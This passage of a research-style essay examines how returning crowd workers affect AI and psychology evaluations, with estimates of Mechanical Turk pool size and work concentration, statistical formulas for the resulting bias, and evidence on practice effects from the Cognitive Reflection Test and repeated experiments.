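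The knowledge transferred well between AI systems. The second test used articles by Claude, which four of the five had never used. Three of those four recognised at least 96% of its articles. The fourth, who relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary, recognised 80% but also mistook 30% of the human articles for AI. The Vicki studies include informal remarks suggesting that people who know one AI can recognise the habits of another, but this test is better evidence for it.

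Experience did not help everyone when the researchers switched to a newer model, o1-Pro. The model often used contractions and slang, which one frequent user took as signs of a human writer, and that person recognised only 16.7% of its articles. After the researchers told o1-Pro to make its writing seem more human, the same person recognised none. The other four still did well, so the majority vote hid this person's errors. An evaluation that relied on one experienced worker might have been less accurate.

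Supporters of the one-session rule take these results as evidence of how much an evaluator's knowledge of an AI's habits can change a score. GPT-4o looks almost indistinguishable from a human writer or very easy to catch, depending on who reads the same 60 articles. The experts give the wrong answer for a developer who wants to know whether AI articles would fool the public. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) tested 1,054 people on news texts and found no significant difference in how they rated AI and human writing. But the experts are the better choice for an editor who wants to catch AI articles before publication.

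The rule against past participants would not have kept the experts out, though. They learned the patterns of AI writing from everyday use of AI, so most of them would have counted as new participants in their first test. A requester who wants people without this knowledge has to ask them how they use AI, because a list of past participants won't show who has it.

A requester may not be able to teach newcomers the same skill in one session. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that training raised people's accuracy at detecting text by GPT-3, a 2020 language model, to only about 55%. But in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), a study of 254 Czech speakers, those who learned immediately whether each answer was right improved significantly. The type of training may explain the difference. Immediate feedback would also teach returning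 workers more than the usual rating task does.

### What exclusion costs

Replacing workers is most expensive when the task needs skills that few people have. Russell and colleagues used the same five experts for all five tests and paid $865 to each expert who completed them. Using different experts for each test would have required 25 people. Only four of their ten recruits qualified, so they would have had to screen about 60 people to find that many, which would have added weeks.

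Keeping the same people can also make a comparison more precise. Some raters are generous and some are harsh, and with separate groups this adds noise to the difference between two systems. If the same people judge both, much of that noise cancels out. With n people in each group, the variance of the difference between the two means is

separate groups: 2σ² / n

same people: 2σ²(1 − ρ) / n

where σ² is the variance of individual scores, assumed equal for both systems, and ρ is the correlation between one person's two scores. If ρ is 0.5, fifty people who judge both systems give the same precision as two separate groups of 100. An evaluator who compares this month's system with last month's would need 50 people instead of 200.

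Excluded workers also lose pay, and many already earn very little. *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation* (2021) cites estimates from 2016 and 2018 that Mechanical Turk workers earned an average of $2 to $5 an hour and that only 4% earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Whatever the wage, a worker who followed the instructions and did careful work loses further work because the requester is worried about what they remember.

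Supporters of the rule can reasonably answer the concern about income by pointing out that the requester still pays someone, and the newcomer may need the money just as much. Total pay falls only if the requester cannot fill the places. They can also argue that most platforms have plenty of people the requester has never recruited, though this argument depends on how many of them are available.

Critics of reusing workers can accept the arithmetic about precision and still object to its use here. The formula describes random variation and assumes that nothing people learned in the first session changes their second score. If people score higher the second time because they remember the task, recruiting more returning workers makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer. Having half the group judge the systems in the opposite order would help, but a laboratory can't do that if the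 second system doesn't exist yet when the first session takes place.

Keeping experienced workers also saves less money when the task needs common skills. Karpinska and colleagues paid $144 for crowd ratings of 200 stories, $187.50 for ratings by teachers they knew and $262.50 for ratings by teachers they hired online. Even if a requester had to find new teachers for each evaluation, the extra $118.50 over crowd ratings would be a modest price for results that distinguish good writing from bad.

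### First use or practised use

Evaluators can resolve much of the disagreement by deciding whether the score should describe first use or use after practice. The maker of an assistant for a museum ticket machine mainly needs to know how it works for first-time users. If programmers use a tool every day, its maker needs to know how it works after several weeks and how updates affect them.

The answer can change which system looks better. Suppose that Marvin's game offers a choice between two AIs. The first is right 80% of the time and its errors follow a simple pattern. The second is right 85% of the time but its errors are random, so practice doesn't help. With newcomers who accept everything, the first earns nothing on average and the second earns 1 cent per object. With people who have learned the pattern, the first earns 3.2 cents and the second still earns 1. If x is the share of objects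 handled by people who know the pattern, the first AI is better when

3.2x > 1

or when x is more than about 31%. An evaluation with only newcomers would choose the second AI even if nearly everyone who used the product had months of practice.

If an evaluation admits whoever turns up, the share of raters who know the pattern (x) depends on who happened to see the task that week. If a quarter of the raters know it in March and half do in June, the winner can change even though neither AI has. An evaluator who wants to measure practised use should decide how much practice raters get and report that amount with the score. An evaluator who wants to measure first use should say that the result may not hold for regular users.

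Experience with an AI system still doesn't justify admitting people who remember a test's hidden items. A programmer who uses an AI every day learns how it tends to behave without seeing the test's answers. Returning workers have similar experience, but they have also seen test items, so an evaluator who wants experienced people still has to give them new questions.

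## How concentrated crowd work is

The number of returning workers in an evaluation depends on how many people the requester can reach and how unevenly those people share the work. If all of Mechanical Turk's 500,000 or more registered workers had been equally active, two studies of 200 people would rarely have shared a participant. Researchers who tried to count active workers found far fewer, and found that a small group did most of the tasks. Their estimates range from about 7,300 to about 250,000 workers, mainly because they counted different things.

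### The origin of the 80/20 claim

The claim that 20% of workers do 80% of the work comes from Greg Little's 2009 count, published on the blog *Deneme* as "How many Turkers are there?" Chattopadhyay and colleagues cited this count to support their one-task rule.

Fort, Adda and Cohen (2011), in *Amazon Mechanical Turk*, used Little's figure to estimate how many people did most of the work. They reasoned in four steps:

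1. In an earlier survey, 1,000 workers reported how many HITs they did each week. They chose ranges rather than exact numbers, so their combined total was somewhere between 138,654 and 395,106.
2. A website that tracked Mechanical Turk counted about 700,000 HITs a week. It missed tasks that workers finished within an hour, and it counted a HIT once even if several people did it. On the advice of the tracker's creator, Fort and colleagues multiplied by 1.7 for the missed tasks and by 5 for the repeats, which gave 5,950,000.
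3. They divided this total by the average number of HITs per worker. An average of 395 implies 15,059 workers, and an average of 139 implies 42,912.
4. If the busiest 20% do 80% of the work, then between 3,011 and 8,582 people did 80% of all HITs.

On this estimate, at most 1.7% of registered workers did most of the work. But the two multipliers were one person's informal guesses, and doubling either would double the estimate. The survey probably made the estimate too low, because people who spend all day on a platform are the most likely to see a survey there. Overrepresenting them makes the average worker look busier, and the crowd smaller, than they really are. Every survey posted on the platform would favour busy workers in the same way, so similar results from several surveys don't support Fort and colleagues' view that any bias was minor. Their result also isn't independent evidence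 for the 80/20 split, since they took the split from Little.

### What the records of studies show

In 2014, a group of researchers measured this concentration more directly by pooling their own records from 132 batches of academic studies. In those batches, 7,498 workers had completed 16,408 HITs, or about 2.2 each. The busiest 10% of workers did 41% of the HITs. The busiest 1%, about 75 people, did 11% and had each taken part in about 24 of the batches, compared with an average of 1.4 for the least active 90%.

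The researchers then posted a survey from a new account, so no worker could have been following it. The busiest 1% of workers in the old records made up 4% of the 300 respondents, and the busiest 10% made up about a quarter. The busiest workers found the survey much faster than expected from their numbers, even though they reported spending no more time on the platform than other workers.

TurkPrime, the company that later became CloudResearch, could see the work of many more requesters. *New Feature* (Litman, 2017), which announced a tool for excluding very active workers, reports that more than 100,000 people took surveys in a year. About 1,000 of them (1%) took 21% of the HITs, and about 10,000 (10%) took 74%. Work was much more concentrated here than in the pooled records. One likely reason is that the pooled records covered only 132 batches, and Mechanical Turk by default let each worker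 do a batch only once, which limited how much more the most active workers could do than the rest.

### Counting workers like fish

None of these records include people who were available but did not take part. To estimate their number, researchers borrowed a method from ecology called capture-recapture. An ecologist catches some fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. If a tenth of a second catch carries the mark, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the lake. With n₁ fish in the first catch, n₂ in the second and m marked fish among the second, the estimated total is

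N = n₁ × n₂ / m

On Mechanical Turk, the worker's identity number serves as the mark. *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers* (Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with two large surveys that ran at the same time. One had 9,950 participants, the other had 3,014, and 1,839 people did both, so the estimated population is 9,950 × 3,014 / 1,839, or about 16,300 workers.

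Stewart and colleagues based their main analysis on 114,460 sessions that 33,408 workers completed for seven laboratories in the United States, Europe and Australia between January 2012 and March 2015. They treated each quarter as a separate sample and used a version of the capture-recapture method that also estimates how many workers join and leave. They estimated that the average laboratory could reach about 7,300 workers in a quarter. All seven together could reach only about 11,800, so they largely shared the same workers. About 26% of workers left each quarter and a similar number of newcomers replaced them, so half the pool changed in about seven months.

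Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018), in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, argued that the capture-recapture method misses most of the crowd. They posted a 30-second survey every 15 minutes for 28 months, let each worker answer once every 30 days, and collected 84,511 responses from 39,461 people. The survey had 2,812 respondents in April 2015 and 2,828 in June, of whom 593 had also answered in April. From these counts, the capture-recapture formula gives an estimate of 13,410 workers. A version that allows for departures gives about 12,000, close to what Stewart and colleagues had found.

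But with 12,000 equally active workers, a typical person should have answered in about 7 of the 28 months. In fact, far more people than expected answered only once, and more than expected answered nearly every time. This breaks the formula, which assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch. If a few fish jump into the net on every trip, both catches contain them, and the ecologist concludes that the lake is small. Difallah and colleagues show that the expected overlap is

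m = (n₁ × n₂ / N) × (1 + V / A²)

where A is the average worker's tendency to take part and V is its variance, a measure of how much workers differ. If all workers are alike, V is zero and the equation reduces to the simple formula. The more they differ, the more the simple formula undercounts.

To correct for this, the researchers fitted a curve to the number of times each person had answered. The curve implied that about 78% of available workers had never answered, which puts the total at 39,461 / (1 − 0.7793), or about 178,800. This result depends on the type of curve they chose, but a method that needs fewer assumptions gave a minimum of 97,579. They concluded that Mechanical Turk had at least 100,000 to 200,000 workers, with about 2,450 available at any moment. Half of the workers left in about 400 days, a much slower turnover than Stewart and colleagues had estimated.

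However, the smaller estimate is more useful to an evaluator who wants to predict how many people will return. The simple formula converts an observed overlap into a pool size, so using it in reverse with 13,410 workers gives the true overlap of 593, while using 178,800 gives only 44. The smaller figure works because a large crowd whose members do very unequal amounts of work produces as many returning workers as a much smaller crowd whose members all do the same amount.

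### Is the pool barely tapped?

Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019), in *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, had less need to estimate because TurkPrime's database held the ID number of every worker who had done a task through the service. They counted 250,810 workers, more than 226,500 of them in the United States. This is a minimum, since it leaves out anyone who never did a TurkPrime task. About 80,000 to 85,000 American workers were active each year from 2016 to 2018, and more than half of them were new that year. About 4,700 new American workers joined each month.

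Robinson and colleagues concluded that researchers were drawing on a small part of Mechanical Turk rather than using it up. Some of the team worked for the company behind TurkPrime, which had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but a direct count of workers leaves little room for bias in their number. Work was also highly concentrated in the same data. Workers with fewer than 1,000 completed HITs made up 72.4% of the crowd and did 12.3% of the tasks, while the most experienced 5.7% did 42.2%.

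These shares are not directly comparable with Litman's, because Robinson and colleagues grouped workers by the total number of HITs each had completed, which they inferred from the strictest entry requirement each worker had met. Someone who did 20,000 tasks years ago and now logs in once a month still belongs to the most experienced group, so the busiest current workers probably do an even larger share of the work.

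The table puts the estimates of crowd size side by side, from largest to smallest.

| Who counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone registered | over 500,000 | Amazon |
| Everyone seen through TurkPrime by 2019 | 250,810 | Robinson and colleagues |
| Everyone available at some point in 28 months | 100,000–200,000 | Difallah and colleagues |
| American workers active in a year | 80,000–85,000 | Robinson and colleagues |
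| Everyone doing HITs around 2010 | 15,059–42,912 | Fort and colleagues |
| Everyone who takes surveys in a month | about 25,000 | Litman |
| Workers one laboratory can reach in a quarter | about 7,300 | Stewart and colleagues |
| The people who do 80% of HITs | 3,011–8,582 | Fort and colleagues |
| Workers available at a given moment | about 2,450 | Difallah and colleagues |

Most of the differences between the counts come from the period covered. When half the workers are new each year, a count over several years will be much larger than a count over a month. The laboratories also restricted who could take part, usually to Americans with good approval ratings, and many eligible workers never saw the studies or weren't interested.

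The one real disagreement is about whether Stewart and colleagues dealt properly with very active workers. When they repeated their analysis without the people who had appeared in ten or more of the 13 quarters, their joint estimate for the seven laboratories rose only from 11,800 to 12,400 workers. Difallah and colleagues reply that this analysis still treats the remaining workers as equally active. TurkPrime's count of 15,000 to 30,000 American workers in a single month supports their objection.

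As these numbers show, supporters of the one-session rule are right that the same people will keep returning if a requester does nothing to prevent it. But the crowd also contained tens of thousands of people whom most requesters never recruited, so a shortage of newcomers was not inevitable.

### Does crowd work follow a Pareto law?

Fort and colleagues compared the 80/20 split to the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that 80% of effects come from 20% of causes. In statistics, a Pareto law is more specific. It says that the busiest fraction p of workers does a share of the work equal to

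p^(1 − 1/a)

where a single number, a, describes the whole crowd. The closer a is to 1, the more concentrated the work. An 80/20 split requires a to be about 1.16. If crowd work really followed a Pareto law, a requester could calculate the share of any group from that one number.

The table shows the value of a that each measurement implies.

| Measurement | Share of the work | Implied a |
|---|---|---|
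| Busiest 20%, Little's split | 80% | 1.16 |
| Busiest 10%, TurkPrime | 74% | 1.15 |
| Busiest 1%, TurkPrime | 21% | 1.51 |
| Busiest 10%, pooled records of 132 batches | 41% | 1.63 |
| Busiest 1%, pooled records of 132 batches | 11% | 1.92 |

TurkPrime's figure for the busiest 10% fits the 80/20 split almost exactly, but its figure for the busiest 1% does not. The pooled records are less concentrated overall, and no single value of *a* fits them either.

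We can check whether the data follow a Pareto law without solving for a. The busiest 1% are the busiest tenth of the busiest 10%, so under a Pareto law their share must be the square of the busiest 10%'s share. For TurkPrime that would be 0.74², or 55%, but the actual share was 21%. For the pooled records it would be 17%, but the actual share was 11%.

In both cases, the people at the very top do less than a Pareto law predicts. This makes sense because a worker has only so many hours in a day and can usually do each study only once, while wealth, the usual example of a Pareto law, has no such limit. Returning workers are therefore mostly a broad group of regulars rather than a few extremely active people. By TurkPrime's figures, blocking the ten busiest people would make little difference to a requester, because about 10,000 others were doing most of the work.

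### How many people two studies share

Concentration has a large effect on how many people return. Suppose a requester can reach 10,000 workers and runs two studies of 200 people each. If everyone is equally active, each worker has a 2% chance of being in each study, so about 4 of the 200 people in the second study will have been in the first.

Now suppose that 2,000 of the workers do 80% of the work. They fill 160 of the 200 places in each study, so each of them has an 8% chance of taking part. The other 8,000 workers fill the remaining 40 places and have a 0.5% chance each. The expected number of people in both studies is

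160 × 0.08 + 40 × 0.005 = 13

The size of the crowd and the size of the studies haven't changed, but more than three times as many people return.

The difference matters more if the requester keeps going. After ten studies with an equally active crowd, the chance that a worker has taken part at least once is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, so about 18% of the people in the eleventh study will have been in an earlier one. With the 80/20 split, 57% of the busy workers and 5% of the others have taken part by then. Since busy workers fill 80% of the places, the returning share of the eleventh study is

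0.8 × 57% + 0.2 × 5% ≈ 46%

The table also shows the same calculation for the pooled records and for TurkPrime. It divides the crowd into the busiest 1%, the next 9% and the remaining 90%, and treats everyone within a group as equally active.

| How the work is shared | People in both of two studies | Returning share of the eleventh study |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 4 | 18% |
| As in the pooled records | 10 | 32% |
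| 80/20 | 13 | 46% |
| As in TurkPrime's figures | 30 | 60% |

In the GuessWhich illustration, four of the 28 players had returned, and that share, one in seven, was enough to spoil the comparison. The returning share would reach one in seven in the ninth study if all workers were equally active, but in the fourth with the 80/20 split.

Even with the 80/20 split, about 8,500 of the 10,000 workers have never taken part after ten studies, yet nearly half the next sample would be returning workers. A requester who looked only at the first number would underestimate how many participants were returning.

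The example leaves out turnover, which reduces the overlap between studies that are far apart. At the rate that Stewart and colleagues estimated, about 30% of workers would still be there after a year. At the slower rate from Difallah and colleagues, about 53% would. If busy workers leave as readily as everyone else, the number of people shared by two studies a year apart would fall from 13 to about 4 or 7. But busy workers may well be less likely to leave, since people who earn a large part of their income on a platform have a reason to stay. If a laboratory tests a new version every week, turnover barely reduces the overlap between one test and the next.

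Many workers return to the same laboratory. In one of the seven laboratories that Stewart and colleagues studied, only 27% of completed HITs came from workers who completed just one for that laboratory. Avoiding other laboratories' regulars is even harder, because 36% of all the workers had taken part in studies for more than one of the seven.

### Why the same people keep turning up

Mechanical Turk gave each task to whoever accepted it first. Moss and Litman, in *The Superworker Sampling Bias on Mechanical Turk*, point out that this favours people who are always watching. The most active workers were also more likely to use scripts and other tools to find good tasks and accept them quickly. People who logged in only occasionally had to choose from what was left. PBS's *Inside Amazon's Hidden Science Factory* describes a worker named Marshall who had seen similar studies hundreds, possibly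 thousands, of times.

Higher pay doesn't seem to widen the pool of workers and may shrink it. When Stewart and colleagues divided their studies by hourly pay, the estimated pool was 8,400 workers for the worst-paid quarter and 6,200 for the best-paid. Moss and Litman likewise found that the share of very active workers in a study rose with its pay. Good pay is desirable for other reasons, but it is likely to attract more regulars, because they see well-paid studies first.

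Work is more concentrated in small batches. Stewart and colleagues estimated that the smallest batches drew on a pool of about 3,400 workers and the largest on about 11,400. The quickest workers fill a small batch within minutes, while a large one stays open long enough for others to find it. Stewart and colleagues warn that their studies also differed in other ways, so only an experiment could show that batch size caused the difference.

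Amazon's prices gave requesters a reason to keep batches small. According to *MTurk notes*, personal notes on the platform by the programmer chbrown, Amazon charged a 20% fee on tasks with up to nine places and 40% on tasks with ten or more. Splitting a study with 200 participants at $1 each into batches of nine would have reduced the fee from $80 to $40. The notes suggest automating the splitting and using a qualification to keep people from doing the same study twice. Even with that qualification, each batch still goes to the quickest workers who haven't yet taken part.

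Requesters also excluded newcomers deliberately. Robinson and colleagues report that most researchers required an approval rating of 95% and at least 100 completed HITs, and that nearly 35% of workers had completed fewer than 100. CommunityData recommends a stricter threshold of 1,000 approved tasks, which would have excluded about 72% of workers.

Robinson and colleagues believe that such requirements are the main reason so few samples contain inexperienced people. But before running an experiment on the subject, they predicted that a study open to everyone would still fill almost entirely with workers who had done at least 1,000 HITs. If that prediction is right, newcomers miss out mostly because they are slower, and removing the requirements alone would change little.

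*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in July 2026. People with fewer than 100 approved submissions were under-represented in all three countries where the survey ran, even though it had no approval requirement. Most Prolific studies don't set such requirements. *What over 1,000,000 participants tell us about online research protocols* (Tomczak, Gordon and colleagues, 2023) found that about 25% of studies on the platform in 2022 filtered by approval rate and 11% by number of previous submissions.

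### Concentration in AI work

Most of the figures so far come from surveys and psychology experiments. Crowd work on AI systems is often more concentrated, partly because it involves thousands of similar tasks that one person can keep doing for weeks.

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic recruited 324 people, nearly all from Mechanical Turk, to try to make language models behave badly, a practice known as red teaming. Each task consisted of five conversations, and people could do as many tasks as they liked. They made 38,961 attempts, and about 50 people made about 80% of them. Those 50 averaged more than 600 attempts each, compared with fewer than 30 for everyone else.

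The researchers repeated their analysis with adjustments for the most prolific workers and for differences in skill, and their main conclusions held. They had also assigned workers to models at random, which makes the comparison between models more reliable. But a worker on their six hundredth attempt may be testing different weaknesses from someone on their first, and the adjustments could not show whether the most prolific workers' success depended on tricks learned from earlier attempts.

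*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's paper on training an early assistant, reports even stronger concentration. Workers chatted with a model and chose the better of two replies at each turn. Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read samples of these workers' conversations, picked the people who wrote well and kept working with them for the rest of the project. In the last phase, they updated the models about once a week for five weeks.

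Here the researchers relied on a small group because they wanted good judges. But crowd workers also supplied the comparisons that the researchers used to rank the models, so some of the people doing the ranking may have talked to earlier versions for months. The researchers caution that their mix of workers changed during the project, which may complicate comparisons over time.

Labelling work shows the same pattern. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) examined three large projects in which workers described pictures, answered questions about them or checked other people's answers. In each project, the busiest 20% of workers did between 89% and 92% of the work. In the picture-description project, the top 1% completed an average of 5,455 tasks each, which took about 45 eight-hour days. *Understanding Workers, Developing Effective Tasks, and Enhancing Marketplace Dynamics* (Jain, Das Sarma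 and colleagues, 2017) studied 27 million tasks on a commercial marketplace that drew workers from several platforms, including Mechanical Turk. The busiest 10% of the 70,000 workers did more than 80% of the tasks.

A few people may also write most of a test. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three sets of questions used to train and test language models. One of the 84 people who worked on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, wrote 24% of it. Five of the 132 who worked on CommonsenseQA wrote about 70% of it. If a company commissioned a secret test that was written this unevenly, then recruited people from the same platform for a human baseline, the test's main writers would already know most of the answers.

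Geva and colleagues worried instead that a model can learn the habits of the people who write the questions. On OpenBookQA, a model's accuracy was up to 23 percentage points lower on questions by people whose work it had not trained on than on a random set of questions. The effect was less consistent in CommonsenseQA and mostly small in MNLI, a much larger set with 380 writers, the busiest of whom produced only 9.6% of the examples. The researchers suggest that MNLI's size and more even spread of work made the model less dependent on individual writers.

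### Figures for current platforms

Some recent projects are much less concentrated. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset in which 3,603 people in five countries, recruited through a data-labelling platform, gave their preferences between AI replies. The median participant had 26 conversations with the AI and the busiest had 249, so no single person dominated the results, but almost everyone got a good deal of practice.

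*3D Arena* (2025), a public site where visitors vote on AI-generated 3D models, had collected 123,243 votes from 8,096 people by May 2025. The median user cast 8 votes, and 3.7% of users cast more than 50. Its makers conclude that the votes are not concentrated among a few "super voters". The published figures don't establish this, because they give the number of frequent voters but not how many votes those people cast. Given these figures, the roughly 300 people in that group could have cast anywhere from 12% to 66% of all votes. A public site could settle the question by reporting the share of votes cast by its most active 1% and 10% of users.

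Sehgal and colleagues report that Prolific has 101,954 active workers in the United States, 53,504 in the United Kingdom and 12,785 in Canada. They also obtained the complete task histories of 408 people, which contain 712,930 entries between December 2022 and February 2026, or about 1,750 per person. These entries include tasks that people started but did not finish.

The researchers measured how unevenly work was spread among these people using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone does the same amount and close to 1 if one person does nearly everything. It was 0.575. If the busiest 20% had done 80% of the tasks, it would have been at least 0.6, so work within this group was slightly less concentrated than the 80/20 split. But the group included only weekly ChatGPT users who had completed more than 10 studies. The figure for the whole platform would almost certainly be higher, because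 it would include people who sign up, do a few surveys and leave.

Two studies of 200 people drawn from a pool as large as Prolific's American one would share fewer than two participants, even with an 80/20 split. But AI evaluations often have more participants and draw on smaller pools. HUMAINE had nearly a quarter as many participants as Prolific has active American workers. If an evaluator accepted only people with experience of judging AI output, and 5,000 people qualified, two studies of 200 would share about 26 participants, or one in eight, with the same 80/20 split.

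## Whether familiarity changes the scores

Returning workers spoil an evaluation only if earlier participation changes how they score. Psychologists have studied this for longer than AI researchers, mostly on Mechanical Turk, and have found effects ranging from none to large. The size of the effect depends heavily on the kind of task people repeated and whether anyone told them the answers.

### The size of the error

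Suppose that returning workers account for a share s of the sessions, and that having taken part before raises their scores by d on average. The mean score is then too high by

error = s × d

If one worker in eight has returned and familiarity raises each returning worker's score by 8 points on a 100-point test, the mean is one point too high. The mean is too low if familiarity lowers scores instead.

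When an evaluator compares two systems, A and B, the error in B's lead over A is

s_B × d_B − s_A × d_A

If half the workers in each test are returning, and each returning worker gains 8 points from familiarity, both systems' scores are 4 points too high but the gap between them is correct. The errors no longer cancel when either the share of returning workers or the number of points they gain differs between the systems.

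A comparison between two systems can be biased if the share of returning workers differs between their tests. For example, a laboratory might test system A when 10% of its workers have taken part before, and system B some months later, when 50% have. If familiarity raises a worker's result by 8 points, A's score is 0.8 points too high and B's is 4 points too high. The comparison therefore favors B by 3.2 points.

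Suppose half the workers in the tests of systems A and B are returning, and A's behavior is easy to learn while B's is not. Familiarity raises the scores from returning workers by 8 points for A and 2 for B. The overall scores are then 4 points too high for A and 1 point too high for B, so A looks 3 points better than it should compared with B. Testing both systems in the same week with the same people would not remove this error.

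An evaluator can work out s from a list of past participants. Estimating d is much harder, because it should include only what people gained by taking part. People who do a lot of tests may have been good at them from the start, so the difference between returning workers and newcomers can be far larger than d.

### Practice at trick questions

The most thorough evidence on repetition concerns the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. The answers are easy to remember and to find online. Woike (2019), in *Upon Repeated Reflection*, cites a 2015 study in which more than 75% of Mechanical Turk workers said they had seen the test before.

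In 2014, the researchers who pooled their records from 132 batches of studies also looked for practice effects. They gave 100 workers the original puzzles and less familiar ones with the same structure. Workers who had done more of the group's earlier HITs scored somewhat higher on the original puzzles (a correlation of 0.23) but hardly any higher on the unfamiliar ones (0.04). If experienced workers were simply better at puzzles, they should have done better on both sets. But the researchers knew only how much work each person had done, not who had seen the test before.

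Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2018), in *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, tracked 14,053 Mechanical Turk workers who took the test between one and 25 times from November 2013 to April 2015. Scores on the three-puzzle test rose by an average of only 0.024 puzzles per repetition. Workers failed 90% of the puzzles they had failed the previous time. In the main series of surveys, workers retook the test 2,022 times after scoring zero, and got a perfect score on only 48 of those attempts.

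When familiarity was measured by asking workers whether they remembered the puzzles, having seen the whole test before appeared to raise scores by 0.829 puzzles, about 35 times the gain per repetition. Meyer and colleagues found two reasons for the discrepancy. People who can solve the puzzles are more likely to remember them, and people who took the test many times scored higher even on their first recorded attempt. An evaluator who compared returning workers with newcomers could also mistakenly attribute a difference in ability to practice.

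Feedback made a much larger difference than repetition. In one series, the researchers told workers which common answers were wrong and let them try again. The 1,298 people who later returned for another series had averaged 1.67 puzzles before the feedback and averaged 2.07 when they returned, a gain of 0.40. If half the people in a sample were returning workers, the error in the mean would be 0.012 puzzles without feedback and 0.20 with it, or 0.4 points and nearly 7 points on a 100-point scale.

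Meyer and colleagues also cite an analysis of tests used by schools and employers, where each repetition raised scores by 0.21 standard deviations, ten times the effect they found. They suggest that people in those settings have more reason to do well and usually find out how they did. They add that people often retake such tests after an unusually bad result, so some of the improvement would have happened anyway.

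GuessWhich gave workers a bonus for good guesses and feedback after every game, the two features that seem to make practice improve scores. The small effect of repeating the reflection test therefore gives little reassurance that tests like GuessWhich can be reused safely.

### When experience lowers the score

Woike's study shows that a remembered answer can also hurt performance. In 2016, he randomly gave 1,966 Mechanical Turk workers one of four versions of the bat-and-ball puzzle. One version looked like the original but removed the trick by pricing the bat at $1, so the ball really does cost 10 cents. In other studies, at least 98% of people solved easy questions of this type.

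Only 83.5% of Woike's workers solved the lookalike puzzle. Another 13.3% answered 5 cents, the solution to the original puzzle. These workers answered faster than those who got it right and had done far more work on the platform. More experienced workers therefore tended to score higher on the original puzzle but lower on the lookalike.

A third version kept the original wording but asked for the price of the bat. More than half the workers gave the price of the ball instead, either the correct price or the tempting wrong one. They had apparently recognised the puzzle and stopped reading. Making small edits to old test items may therefore replace one error with another, because returning workers answer the question they remember.

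Woike's results also suggest that general experience mattered less than having seen this particular puzzle. Among workers who said they had not seen it, the share who solved the original version was about the same however many HITs they had done. Among those who said they recognised it, the share rose with experience to about 80%. Recognition was self-reported, and Meyer and colleagues found such reports misleading, so some of the workers who said they recognised the puzzle were probably just good at puzzles.

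On another commercial panel, where people had less exposure to the test, 11.7% of 1,238 participants solved the original puzzle, compared with 43.5% of Woike's workers. A developer comparing a model with people on this puzzle would get very different human baselines from the two crowds. Practice may explain only part of that gap, since the crowds also differed in other ways.

### Why a robust test can still give a wrong baseline

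Several researchers have concluded that the reflection test remains valid when people take it repeatedly, mostly meaning that it still predicts other things about a person. In Meyer and colleagues' data, for instance, people's last scores predicted their results on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, about as well as their first scores did. Woike describes an analysis of more than 3,000 people whose first and last scores were highly correlated (0.81).

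But a correlation doesn't change if everyone's score rises by the same amount, and in that analysis about 26% of people scored higher the last time, while only 10% scored lower. A general rise hardly matters to a psychologist who wants to rank people from least to most reflective, but it raises a human baseline, which is an average. The reassuring result for a baseline is the tiny gain per repetition that Meyer and colleagues found, and that applies only to people who got no feedback.

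### Repeating whole experiments

Most psychology experiments compare two conditions, much as an AI evaluation compares two systems, so they test more directly whether familiarity distorts a comparison.

In *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes* (2015), by Jesse Chandler and colleagues, people did the same 12 tasks twice, a few days, a week or a month apart. The average difference between conditions shrank from 0.82 standard deviations the first time to 0.63 the second, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant*. A researcher would need about 70% more people to detect the smaller effect as reliably, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size ((0.82 / 0.63)² ≈ 1.7).

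The effect shrank most among people who switched conditions between sessions. For example, an experiment might test whether people trust advice more when it appears to come from a doctor than from an AI. Someone who read the advice under the doctor's name last week and sees it under the AI's name today can guess what the researchers are testing. Chandler and colleagues had no direct evidence of the cause, though. They suggested that practice, further thought about the tasks or changes in motivation might explain it.

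A different group of psychologists found no such decline in 2018. They ran nine well-known experiments on perception, memory and language, each with about 160 Mechanical Turk workers who took part twice, three or four days apart. Half the workers got the same materials the second time, and half got new ones. All nine effects appeared in both sessions and were, if anything, slightly larger in the second. Whether the materials were new made no difference.

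The workers had still learned something, because they often responded faster the second time. But each person did every condition, so a general gain in speed applied to both sides of the comparison and largely cancelled out. In terms of the formula, s and d were the same for both conditions. The purpose of the tasks was also hard to guess, so people had little opportunity to adjust their behaviour. The researchers chose these effects because they were known to be robust, so the result shows only that some experiments can withstand repetition.

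The evidence from cooperation games, in which people choose between keeping money and sharing it with a group, is harder to interpret. Stewart and colleagues note that cooperation on Mechanical Turk declined over time, "perhaps as the result of too much experience or learning", and cite work by David Rand and others. Rand's group studied whether people cooperate more when they have to decide quickly, and some psychologists have blamed experienced participants for weakening such effects.

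But *Is intuition really cooperative?*, a later paper on the same theory, points out that many people in the key experiments missed the time limit, and that the effect appeared only when researchers excluded them. If the original effect is in doubt, its decline is weak evidence about the effect of experience. The crowd also changed quickly, so average cooperation could have fallen because different people took part, rather than because the same people learned.

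### Which tasks are vulnerable

Tasks with right answers are vulnerable when people can find out the answers and have a reason to remember them. Tasks that depend on surprise or deception are also vulnerable, because they work properly only once. Stewart and colleagues warn that workers may learn what researchers want from the explanations given at the end of earlier studies, and that workers deceived in one study may be suspicious of the next. Tasks are much safer if each person completes every condition and the purpose is hard to guess.

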